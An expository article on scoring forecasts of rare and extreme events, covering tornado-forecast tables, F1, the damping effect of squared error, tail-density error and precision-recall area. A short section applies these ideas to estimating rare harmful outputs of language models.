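# Evaluating predictions of rare and extreme events: tail densities, precision-recall area, F1 and tail-weighted scores

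## What counts as an extreme event and how forecasts of it are counted

An extreme event is one in which a measured quantity is far outside its usual range, such as a record temperature, a flood crest or a sudden burst of drag on a structure. Forecast verification compares forecasts with what then happened. For ordinary conditions, a common method is to average the errors over all cases and prefer the model with the smaller average. That average is little help with extremes because they make up so few of the cases. Researchers have proposed several other measures, each with a sensible rationale, but these often rank different models first.

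### Thresholds and event rates

The observable y is a single number that instruments can record in every case, such as the next day's highest wind speed at one station. An evaluator chooses an event threshold a and counts a case as extreme when y exceeds a. The event rate ω is the share of cases that are extreme.

The evaluator can fix a on physical grounds, for instance at 50 knots, and ω is then whatever the climate delivers. The other route is to choose ω first. Rudy and Sapsis (2021), in *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, train neural networks to foresee extremes in simulated turbulent flows and set

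a = F⁻¹(1 − ω),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of y and F⁻¹ its quantile function. With ω = 0.01 the event threshold is the 99th percentile, and a test set of 10,000 cases holds about 100 events by construction. This makes different systems comparable, although a one-in-a-hundred wind at a sheltered site may do no damage at all. The threshold may also vary from case to case. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, count a heat record whenever the temperature at a grid point exceeds the highest value for that calendar month between 1979 and 2017, so every place has twelve thresholds of its own.

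A forecast is either a point forecast, which gives one number ŷ for each case, or a probabilistic forecast, which gives a whole distribution for y and therefore the probability that y will exceed a. A point forecast doesn't give this probability, so to turn it into a yes or no the evaluator needs a second number, the warning threshold b, and counts the model as forecasting an extreme when ŷ exceeds b. The threshold b need not equal a. Guth and Sapsis (2019), in *Machine Learning Predictors of Extreme Events Occurring in Complex Dynamical Systems*, keep the two separate because in their set-up any function of the earlier observations may serve as a predictor, whatever its units. Setting b = a, the convention of matched thresholds, makes sense only if ŷ is on the same scale as y.

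### Four counts and the ratios built on them

Once both thresholds are in place, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Event occurred | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | hit | false alarm |
| No warning | miss | correct negative |

Four ratios do most of the work in what follows:

- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of warnings that were right
- recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of events that a warning preceded
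- frequency bias, B = (hits + false alarms) / (hits + misses), the number of warnings divided by the number of events
- F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

Meteorologists use "probability of detection" for recall and "success ratio" for precision, as in JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the reference site of an international working group on the subject. Recall equals B times precision, so F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + B). When a model warns exactly as often as events occur (B = 1), precision, recall and F1 are equal.

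### Finley's tornadoes

The standard worked example is the set of tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued in the spring of 1884 for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the 2,803 forecasts into one table: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. The event rate was 51/2,803, or 1.8%.

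Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6% over the whole set. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never warned of a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. The table below compares Finley's record with that strategy and three others. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, worked out two of them: discarding about half of Finley's warnings by coin toss, and issuing 100 warnings at random.

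| Strategy | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's forecasts | 96.6% | 0.28 | 0.55 | 1.96 | 0.37 |
| Half of his warnings dropped at random | 97.4% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 100 warnings at random | 94.7% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| Always warn | 1.8% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 55 | 0.04 |
| Never warn | 98.2% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finley's accuracy rises when he drops correct and false warnings alike, and it is highest when he issues no warnings at all. F1 ranks his actual forecasts first, well above chance. The row for constant warning also shows why F1 uses a harmonic mean. An ordinary average of precision and recall would give constant warning 0.51, better than Finley's 0.41, whereas the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two.

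Stephenson thought the frequency bias of 1.96 was more likely due to an observing network too sparse to catch every tornado than to overforecasting. Finley himself had complained that some 800 reporting stations were not enough. If the network did miss tornadoes, some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody recorded. Finley also forecast only conditions "favorable for tornadoes", a weaker claim than the yes-or-no reading that he and later analysts have used to score his forecasts.

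None of the ratios in the list above uses the correct negatives, which is mostly a strength for rare events. Adding 10,000 tornado-free winter days without a warning to Finley's table raises accuracy to 99.3% but leaves F1 at 0.37. Guth and Sapsis prove more generally that adding or removing cases below both thresholds does not change precision or recall. The number of correct negatives is also often unknown, as Glahn (2005) noted for modern tornado warnings.

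F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Stephenson observes that failing to forecast a tornado generally does more damage than forecasting one that never comes, and JWGFVR gives fog at airports as a case where deliberate over-warning may be justified. Rudy and Sapsis use F1 themselves but concede that it will not reflect how useful a model is when the two errors have very different consequences.

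Other scores can be computed from the same four counts. Within six months of Finley's paper, Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had each proposed one, and these scores give Finley's forecasts 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142 respectively. Peirce's score is recall minus the share of non-events that drew a warning. With events this rare, the second term is small (0.026 for Finley), so the score is close to recall. Gilbert also proposed hits / (hits + misses + false alarms), now called the threat score, which is 0.228 for Finley. F1 rises whenever the threat score does, so the two always rank forecasts in the same order.

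### Why squared error is nearly blind to extremes

Most models that forecast a continuous quantity learn by minimising the mean squared error, the average of (ŷ − y)². Rudy and Sapsis rewrite that average as an integral over the true value:

MSE = ∫ p(y) · E[(ŷ − y)² | y] dy,

where p(y) is the density of the observable and the second factor is the typical squared error when the truth is y. In the tail p(y) is close to zero, and it multiplies whatever errors the model makes there.

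Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but usually not enough to offset how rare extreme events are. Suppose 1% of cases are extreme, and measure errors in standard deviations of y. Model A has a typical error of 0.50 on ordinary cases and 2.0 on extremes, which gives a mean squared error of 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.288. Model B has typical errors of 0.45 and 2.6, which give 0.268. Model B scores better even though its errors on extremes are 30% larger, because its errors on ordinary cases are 10% smaller.

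Low weight is only half of the trouble, and a larger sample of extremes would not cure the other half. Let x stand for everything the model sees before it forecasts. For a given x, the expected squared error of an output c is

E[(y − c)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − c)².

The model's output doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero when c = E[y | x], so the best output is the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes that could follow from x. *Uncertainty and Error Quantification for Data-Driven Reynolds-Averaged Turbulence Modelling* (2025) derives the same result for neural networks in the limit of unlimited training data.

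An average varies less than the things it averages. The law of total variance makes this exact:

Var(y) = Var(E[y | x]) + E[Var(y | x)].

The left side is the variance of the truth, and the first term on the right is the variance of the ideal forecast, which is the conditional mean. They differ by the variance in y that x does not determine, so the forecast has the smaller variance unless y is perfectly predictable. By Jensen's inequality, the average amount by which the forecast exceeds any threshold t, counting zero when it does not, is also no larger than the same average for the truth. The smaller variance alone would not guarantee this for any particular threshold.

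*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple numerical example. Suppose the truth and the forecast are both normally distributed with mean 0, the truth has standard deviation 1, the forecast has standard deviation σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. The expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is smallest at σ = ρ. With ρ = 0.8, a forecast with realistic variability (σ = 1) has an error of 0.40, while a damped one (σ = 0.8) has an error of 0.36. With ρ = 0.5, the realistic forecast has an error of 1, no better than issuing the long-run average every day. A storm forecast in the wrong place is penalised once where the storm occurred and again where it was forecast, which meteorologists call a double penalty. A model that minimises squared error therefore learns to flatten its storms.

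The effect on warnings at matched thresholds grows quickly with rarity. For the damped forecast at ρ = 0.8:

| Event rate ω | Event threshold a | Share of forecasts above a | Frequency bias B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.18% | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.0056% | 0.06 |

At the rarest level, a model that does exactly what it was trained to do issues about one warning for every 18 events.

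Real weather models behave much like the Gaussian example. Subich and colleagues followed GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, through training. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, the ratio of forecast amplitude to true amplitude closely tracked the correlation between forecast and truth, as the formula predicts, and the smoothing increased as the forecasts reached further ahead. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), researchers at the energy trader RWE and at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, compared ten AI weather models in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*. They found that all the models trained on squared error lost fine-scale variance, in proportion to how much of it was unpredictable. In the comparison by Biegert and colleagues, three AI models forecast heat records too rarely, with frequency biases between 0.37 and 0.60. The physics-based model of the European Centre for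 Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces one possible course of the weather rather than an average over many, forecast them too often, with a frequency bias of 1.52.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether thin tails are a fault depends on what one wants from a forecast, and two notions help to separate the possible answers.

Calibration means that a forecast value matches the average outcome when the model issues that value. For probabilities, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the event occurring in a share p of all cases with a forecast of p. A forecaster who had always given each of Finley's districts a 1.8% chance of a tornado would have been perfectly calibrated over those three months, but the forecasts would have been useless because they wouldn't have shown when or where a tornado was more likely.

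That forecaster lacks discrimination, the degree to which forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Discrimination does not depend on the scale of the forecast, since Dimitriadis and colleagues' tool for diagnosing it gives the same result after any strictly increasing transformation of the forecast values. For example, a river model whose output is always exactly half the true water level will miss most floods if the operator compares that output with the real flood mark. Yet the model ranks every day correctly, and an operator who knows to double its output has a perfect forecast.

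Both notions carry over to point forecasts. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, split a mean score, the squared error among them, into three parts:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

where uncertainty, for squared error, is the variance of the truth and so the same for every model. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.8 it equals 1. The realistic forecast and the damped one both have a discrimination of 0.64, because one is just a rescaled copy of the other. They differ only in miscalibration, 0.04 against 0, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.40 and 0.36. So the damped forecast is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the mean, and it still crosses the 99th percentile less than a fifth as often as the truth does. Which of the two is the better forecast of extremes is not something the arithmetic can decide.

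Evaluators have answered that question in four ways. Some compare the distribution of the model's outputs with the true distribution to see whether extreme values occur as often as they should. Others ignore the scale of the outputs and check only whether the model ranks extreme cases above ordinary ones, which they measure by the area under the precision-recall curve as the warning threshold varies. A third group applies a stricter test, setting the warning threshold equal to the event threshold and measuring, usually with F1, how many warnings were right and how many events were caught. A fourth group requires a full probability distribution and grades it with a proper score that gives extra weight to the tail. With a proper score, forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the true distribution.

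## Judging a model by the tail of its output distribution

An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how often the water exceeds each level, but not on which days, because the wall will stand for decades. An insurer pricing flood cover over many years needs much the same information, as does a risk analyst estimating how often a reservoir will overflow. For these users, a model is good if extreme values occur among its outputs as often as they do in reality.

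Getting this frequency wrong can be expensive. Suppose that daily peak water levels follow a normal distribution, and that the engineer uses the damped forecast from the previous section, whose standard deviation is 0.8 times the true one. That forecast exceeds a level of 3.23 true standard deviations above the mean about once in a hundred years, so the engineer builds the wall to that height. Water actually goes over the wall every four to five years, even though the damped forecast scores best on squared error.

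There is also a more technical argument. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow until the simulated weather on a given date is unrelated to the real weather on that date. A simulation that runs for decades can't get the days right, so its users can only hope that it gets the statistics right. For example, *A probabilistic framework for learning non-intrusive corrections to long-time climate simulations* (2024) describes a neural network that corrects a simulation of a simplified atmospheric flow that needs little computing power. The training data covered 1,000 time units and the test covered 34,000, because the aim was to estimate the probability of extremes too rare to be expected even once in the training data. Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* that accurate short-range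 predictions do not guarantee accurate tail probabilities or return levels (a return level is the value exceeded on average once in a given period).

### From outputs to a density

To get a distribution out of a forecasting model, run it on a large number of inputs that are representative of real conditions, write down the outputs, and throw away the record of which input produced which output. What remains is a pile of numbers with a density of its own:

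p̂(y) = d/dy P(ŷ ≤ y),

where P(ŷ ≤ y) is the share of inputs for which the model's output is at most y. This is the density that the model induces. It can be compared with p(y), the density of the true values over the same inputs.

The density of a model's outputs depends on the inputs as well as the model. A flood model tested on ten wet winters will produce a fatter upper tail than the same model tested on ten ordinary ones. Comparing the density of the forecasts with that of the true values is therefore fair only when both cover the same cases.

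### The density-tail error

Rudy and Sapsis measure the mismatch between the two densities with

D(p, p̂) = (1 / |Ω|²) ∫_Ω |log p(y) − log p̂(y)| dy,

where Ω is the range of values that both densities cover, |Ω| is its width and the logarithms are natural. A perfect score is zero.

Dividing the integral by |Ω| once would give the average gap between the two log densities. Rudy and Sapsis divide by it a second time to penalise models whose outputs overlap with only a small part of the true range. If the average gap stays the same, halving the overlap doubles D. The second division also gives D units, so D for a water-level forecast would be about 3.3 times larger in metres than in feet. Rudy and Sapsis avoid this by first rescaling the true values to unit variance.

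The logarithms are there because densities in the tail are tiny, and so are the differences between them. The damped forecast shows this well:

| Standard deviations above the mean | True density | Forecast density | Difference | Difference of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.100 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.228 | 0.014 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 2.31 |

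At three standard deviations from the mean, the forecast density is a tenth of the true density. This error is 25 times smaller than the harmless error at the centre when measured as a difference in densities, but ten times larger when measured as a difference in log densities.

A tenfold error in the model's density contributes log 10, or about 2.3, per unit of width, whether the two densities are 0.1 and 0.01 or 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and whether the model's density is too high or too low. If the shared range is 8 standard deviations wide, a tenfold error over one of them adds 2.3/64, or 0.036, to D. A hundredfold error would add twice as much.

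The Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ p log(p/p̂) dy, is a more familiar way to compare two densities. It also contains a log ratio, but multiplies it by p, so a tenfold error where the true density is 0.001 counts one hundredth as much as the same error where the density is 0.1. *A probabilistic framework for learning non-intrusive corrections to long-time climate simulations* uses this divergence to measure overall accuracy and the unweighted integral of the log differences to measure accuracy for extremes.

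### Where the measure comes from

The comparison of log densities began as a way to decide which simulations to run. Mohamad and Sapsis (2018), in *A sequential sampling strategy for extreme event statistics in nonlinear dynamical systems*, wanted the distribution of wave loads on an offshore platform. They knew the distribution of θ, the length and height of a group of waves, and had a simulator that computes the load T(θ). Each simulation took several hours, so they could not run many.

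Their method fits a Gaussian process to the runs already made. This is a statistical model that passes through the known results and gives a standard deviation σ(θ) for its own uncertainty everywhere else. Feeding the distribution of waves through the upper and lower confidence limits, T + 1.96σ and T − 1.96σ, produces two densities for the load, f⁺ and f⁻. The gap between them is

Q = ½ ∫ |log f⁺(s) − log f⁻(s)| ds,

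and the next simulation to run is the one that would make Q smallest.

Mohamad and Sapsis show why Q needs the logarithms. With them, when the number of runs is large, the integrand of Q has the density of the load in its denominator. Uncertainty about a rare load is divided by a small number, so Q stays large until the simulator has been run on the waves that cause such loads. Without the logarithms, Q could converge even if the simulator had been run only on common waves. For the first few runs, however, they use a version without logarithms to get the bulk of the distribution right before turning to the tails.

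With 10 to 20 well-chosen simulations, they approximated the platform's load distribution accurately. In a smaller test on an oscillator driven by random noise, their error in the log density was nearly ten times lower than that of a standard design that spreads runs evenly over the possible inputs. Rudy and Sapsis took the comparison from two later papers on the same problem, *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics* (Sapsis, 2019) and *Bayesian Optimization with Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling* (2020), and used it to score finished forecasting models.

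Using D to grade forecasts is a bigger change from the original method than it looks. The Gaussian process in that method has to reproduce the simulated load for every wave the simulator has tried, so it can't reach the right density by predicting the wrong loads. The convergence proof shows only that the density approaches the true density as the estimated load for each wave approaches the true load. Grading forecasts would require the converse, that a model with the right density also makes the right forecasts.

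### Perfect scores for bad forecasts

The reverse is false. If we shuffle the true values from a test set at random and submit the result as a forecast, both lists contain the same numbers. The two densities are therefore identical however we estimate them, and D is zero, the best possible score.

The shuffled forecast is useless for predicting what will happen on a particular day. In a test set of 10,000 cases with 100 extremes, it issues 100 warnings at matched thresholds, and on average one of them is right. Precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.01, the same as for warnings issued at random. Its expected squared error is twice the variance of the true values, which is double the error from always predicting their mean.

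D can't detect this because it depends only on the marginal distributions of the true values and the forecasts, each taken alone. Hits and false alarms also depend on which forecast is paired with which true value. A perfect tail does guarantee a frequency bias of 1 at every threshold. The river model that halves every water level has the opposite fault, since its ranking is perfect but its density is badly wrong.

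The second weakness affects D even as a measure of tails, because the integral covers only the range that both densities share. Suppose the truth is normal, and a model reproduces its density exactly up to the 99th percentile but never forecasts anything higher, with the missing 1% spread proportionally over the rest. The log densities then differ by only 0.01 across the shared range. With 10,000 cases, that range is about 6.2 standard deviations wide, and D is 0.002. For the damped forecast, which does produce some extremes, D is about 0.12. So a model that can never predict a one-in-a-hundred event scores 75 times better than one that predicts such events too rarely. The second division by |Ω| was meant to penalise a short range, but it has almost no effect when the gap between the log densities is so small.

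Rudy and Sapsis saw a milder case in their own experiments on one turbulent flow. At the longest lead time they tried, the networks trained on squared error had the best D, although their density clearly underestimated the extremes. Those networks also had the most accurate densities in the middle of the distribution, and D weights each unit of width there the same as in the tail. It also weights the lower tail as heavily as the upper one, even if only high values are dangerous.

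The densities are also hard to estimate. Rudy and Sapsis acknowledge that D depends strongly on the support (the full range of possible values) and on the density in sparse regions, and that neither is easy to determine from data. They use the range between the smallest and largest observed values as the support, which they note is an underestimate. D therefore depends on the size of the test set. For the damped forecast, it rises from about 0.12 with 10,000 cases to about 0.16 with a million, because the larger sample reaches further into the tails.

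The tails contain very few cases to count. If the true range in the 10,000-case example is divided into 100 bins, a bin at three standard deviations holds on average about 3.4 true values and 0.34 forecasts. The tenfold gap in the table above therefore compares a handful of cases with a bin that is usually empty. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the evaluator has to smooth the estimates or replace zero with a small number, and the log gap depends heavily on that choice. When Rudy and Sapsis estimate densities for use in training, they smooth a 100-bin histogram with a Gaussian process that falls back to a density of 10⁻¹⁶ away from the data, and then add 10⁻⁵. If the true density is 10⁻⁴ and a model has no outputs nearby, a substitute value of 10⁻⁵ gives a log gap of 2.3, and one of 10⁻¹⁶ gives a gap of 27.6.

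Comparing exceedance probabilities avoids some of this, because the probability of exceeding a level adds up everything above it and so is less noisy than the density in one narrow bin. It is also the number the engineer wants. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) measures tail error as the average difference between the logarithms of these probabilities beyond the 95th percentile of the true data. The levels compared depend only on the true data, so a model with no tail is still penalized. An evaluator still needs a rule for levels that the model never exceeds.

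### When frequency is enough

A defender of the density view can argue that the shuffled forecast does no harm, since an engineer who designs a wall from shuffled water levels still builds it to the right height. Penalizing the forecast for getting the days wrong would test it on a task it was not meant for.

I think this reply succeeds for the sea wall, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to.

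The shuffled list works only because someone had already measured the true values, and an engineer with that record could read the frequencies from it directly. A model is useful for predicting what the record doesn't cover, such as a changed climate or levels that nobody has yet observed. A good D on past data supports such an extrapolation only if whatever produced the correct tail in the past will also produce it in those cases.

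Many users also need more than the frequency at one point. Thiel and colleagues therefore score their model on the size of the area that exceeds a threshold, as well as on the density tail and the exceedance frequency. Timing matters too, because three floods in one week do more damage than three floods in three separate years, and shuffling removes that difference. Anyone who has to order an evacuation also needs to know the day. *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events* (Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis, 2026), which deals with real-time warnings, requires a useful warning signal to have few false positives and few false negatives. Comparing marginal densities cannot show whether a signal meets that requirement.

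### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models face the engineer's problem at much lower event rates. If a model answers a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-hundred-million failure will happen about ten times a day. Ordinary testing won't reveal it, because a test of n answers will almost always contain no failures when their probability is far below 1/n, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

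Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for estimating how often a small model, given random input of a certain kind, will output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. They used three models and eight kinds of input, and found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs.

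Squared error would be a poor way to score the estimates. Putting a one-in-a-billion event at one in a million is a thousandfold mistake, yet its squared error is smaller than that of a 20% mistake on an event with probability 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − log(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. Like the log difference in D, it depends only on the ratio of the two. Unlike D, it is a proper scoring rule and treats the two directions differently: an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4.

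On the largest of the three models, the best constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling, had an average loss of 2.62. A method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations reached 2.16. The best method, which searches for inputs that trigger the token and then corrects for having searched, reached 1.48. A single estimate about 11 times too high, or 4 times too low, would also have a loss of 1.48. Many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would not be available in a real application.

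Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the need for that adjustment with a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When they rescored the benchmark with roughly equal penalties for over- and underestimates, their new method beat the activation method on two of the three models and tied on the third. The activation method scored better when the loss penalized underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

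Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Using 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Ten points is a small number to fit, and they acknowledge that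 the result is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

When p is small, measuring it for each query takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed with importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare outcome is more common and reweights the results. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, this method's estimates match those from brute-force sampling. The paper also shows that testing one answer per query can miss most of the queries a model sometimes answers harmfully. Judged by their top-ranked responses alone, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. Over 10,000 random samples per query, Llama answered 74.0% of the queries harmfully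 at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.

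## Judging a model by how well it ranks cases

Evaluators who judge a model by how well it ranks cases match each forecast with its outcome, which D does not do, but they ignore the size of the outputs.

### The warning threshold as a setting

They argue that the operator, not the model, sets the warning threshold. In the Gaussian example, with a correlation of 0.8 and an event rate of 1%, the damped forecast catches 12% of events when the warning threshold equals the event threshold of 2.33, and 64% of its warnings are right. If the operator lowers the warning threshold to 1.86, the forecast warns as often as events occur, and precision and recall are both 38%. The realistic forecast is a rescaled copy of the damped one, so it gives exactly the same warnings at 2.33. Penalising the damped forecast for its thin tail therefore penalises it for something the operator can correct by changing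 the threshold.

Leaving the threshold open also lets each user set it according to the consequences of a wrong prediction. An airport where a false alarm only delays a few flights may want a lower threshold than a city where one forces the evacuation of a district, and both can use the same model. Evaluators can also score predictors whose units differ from those of y. Guth and Sapsis, for example, use the strength of a single wave component to predict bursts of energy dissipation in a fluid.

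However, moving the threshold cannot correct a wrong ranking. Suppose tomorrow's wind has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at one station, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 at another. A model trained on squared error predicts the mean, so it ranks the first station higher. But if both winds are normally distributed, the second is nearly nine times as likely to exceed 2.33 (3.4% against 0.4%). The best ranking orders cases by the probability that y exceeds a, and the conditional mean gives that order only if the uncertainty is similar in every case.

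Collard, Gentine and Zheng (2025), in *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction*, found that this matters for heat. Their model produced 50 forecasts of the temperature at each place and day. They converted each forecast to a score s between 0 and 1, its percentile in the local climate, and combined the scores with a power mean:

ŝ = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p).

The power mean of the 50 scores equals their ordinary average when p = 1 and approaches the highest score as p grows. For forecasts seven days ahead, it separated hot days from ordinary ones better than the mean forecast did at every quantile tested. Both its advantage and the best value of p grew as the heat became more extreme.

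### From a ranked list to an area

To measure the quality of a ranking, first fix the event threshold a, and with it the event rate ω. Then sort the cases by output, highest first, and lower the warning threshold b through the list. Recall rises each time b passes an event, and precision falls each time it passes a non-event. Suppose a list of 20 cases has four events, in places 1, 3, 4 and 10:

| Warnings issued | Events caught | Recall | Precision |
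|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve. It usually slopes downwards, but not always, as the rise from 0.67 to 0.75 shows. The area under it is

α(ω) = ∫₀¹ s(r; ω) dr,

where s(r; ω) is the precision at recall r. With a finite list, a common estimate is the average precision, which is the mean of the precisions at the places where events occur. Here it is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.40)/4 = 0.70. A perfect ranking scores 1, and in a large sample an uninformed one scores ω, because a share ω of its warnings is right wherever the threshold lies.

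Guth and Sapsis prove that precision falls to ω as recall approaches one. An operator who warns in every case, as in the last row of the table, is right exactly as often as events occur, so precision equals ω. A perfect ranking reaches full recall while its precision is still 1, and the curve then drops vertically to ω as the operator adds needless warnings.

They also prove that precision and recall depend only on the joint distribution of forecasts and true values and on the two thresholds. Applying the same strictly increasing transformation to the forecasts and the warning threshold leaves both ratios unchanged. Since α(ω) covers every warning threshold, transforming the forecasts doesn't change it. The same holds for the true values and their threshold, so an evaluator can use wave heights or their logarithms.

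α(ω) and D therefore each miss errors that the other detects. The river model that halves every water level has an α of 1 despite its poor density, while the shuffled forecast has a perfect D but an α of about 0.01 at an event rate of 1%. The realistic and damped Gaussian forecasts both have an α of 0.34, so α cannot show which has a realistic tail. A user who needs the outputs on the right scale has to recalibrate them separately.

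This protection applies only when the transformation is the same for every case. If a model's predictions are 5 degrees too low in the mountains and 5 degrees too high on the coast, it may rank the days at each station perfectly and still have a poor α when the evaluator pools the stations.

### One number for all event rates

The area still depends on ω, which the evaluator has to choose. Guth and Sapsis consider two ways to remove that choice. One is to average α over all event rates, which gives the volume under the surface that precision forms above recall and event rate:

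V = ∫₀¹ α(ω) dω.

An uninformed predictor has a V of 0.5. The average gives every rate equal weight, so events rarer than 1% contribute only a hundredth of it. Guth and Sapsis therefore propose the maximum adjusted area,

α* = max over ω of (α(ω) − ω),

which subtracts the score of an uninformed predictor and keeps the rate at which the model gains most over it.

They designed α* for systems in which extremes form a population of their own. An internal instability may push such a system from its quiet state into a burst, with few cases in between. At a given recall, precision then peaks at the event threshold that separates the two populations. Their test case is a joint distribution with two round Gaussian clusters, one for quiet cases and one for extremes, in which the forecast carries no information within a cluster. If the clusters are so far apart that they never overlap, the scores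 follow directly from the definitions:

| Size of the extreme cluster relative to the quiet one | V | α* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

The predictor in the second row identifies every extreme, but its V is barely above chance. Guth and Sapsis found the same pattern when they varied the size and separation of the clusters. V was largest when the clusters were far apart and about equal in size, while α* was high even when the extreme cluster was small.

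Their other test case was a single elongated Gaussian cloud with no separate population of extremes. There V and α* rose and fell together, so α* added little. It can also mislead in this setting, as the forecast with a correlation of 0.8 shows:

| Event rate ω | α(ω) | α(ω) − ω | α(ω) / ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 190 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 34 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 15% | 0.67 | 0.52 | 4.4 |
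| 30% | 0.79 | 0.49 | 2.6 |

The maximum occurs at an event rate near 15%, so α* describes how well the forecast picks out days that come about once a week. Someone who needs warnings of a one-in-a-thousand storm could choose the wrong model by comparing α*, because another model might rank those storms better and still do worse at 15%. The two models might also reach their maxima at different event rates, so that comparing their α* values means comparing them on different tasks.

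Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis describe α* as highlighting the regime where a model best separates extreme from quiet states, and consider it particularly suitable for rare events. That is right for the two clusters. For a smooth tail, the best regime depends on how one measures the gain. Subtracting the chance score puts it at an event rate of 15%, while dividing by the chance score puts it at the lowest rate in the table. Users who know which event rate matters should look at α at that rate. Evaluators who report α* can at least state the rate at which it occurs.

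### Waves and turbulence

Guth and Sapsis tried their criteria on two simulated systems, using each criterion to select a predictor. One was the Majda–McLaughlin–Tabak model, a one-dimensional equation for deep-water waves in which energy sometimes focuses into a very large wave group. Their predictor summed the wave field around each point with two bell-shaped weightings, one narrow and one wide. They used a search to adjust the two widths and weights to forecast the largest amplitude a short time later.

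Searches that maximised F1, V or α* ended with similar settings, with most of the weight on the narrow component and some on the wide one. The physical explanation is that a large wave needs a local seed and enough energy in the surrounding water. Minimising the total error rate led to longer length scales and a predictor that had slightly better precision at very low recall but was worse over the rest of the curve. Precision stayed near 50% because a wave group that is about to focus looks much like one that has just dispersed, and the predictor discards the phase information that could tell them apart.

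The second system was Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid flow that is driven by a steady, wave-shaped force and has intermittent bursts of energy dissipation. Guth and Sapsis scored individual Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the flow varies at a given wavelength and direction. The coefficient with the same wavelength and direction as the force did well by every criterion and stood out most clearly under α* and F1. An earlier analysis of the governing equations had singled out the same coefficient, so Guth and Sapsis had recovered a known mechanism from data alone.

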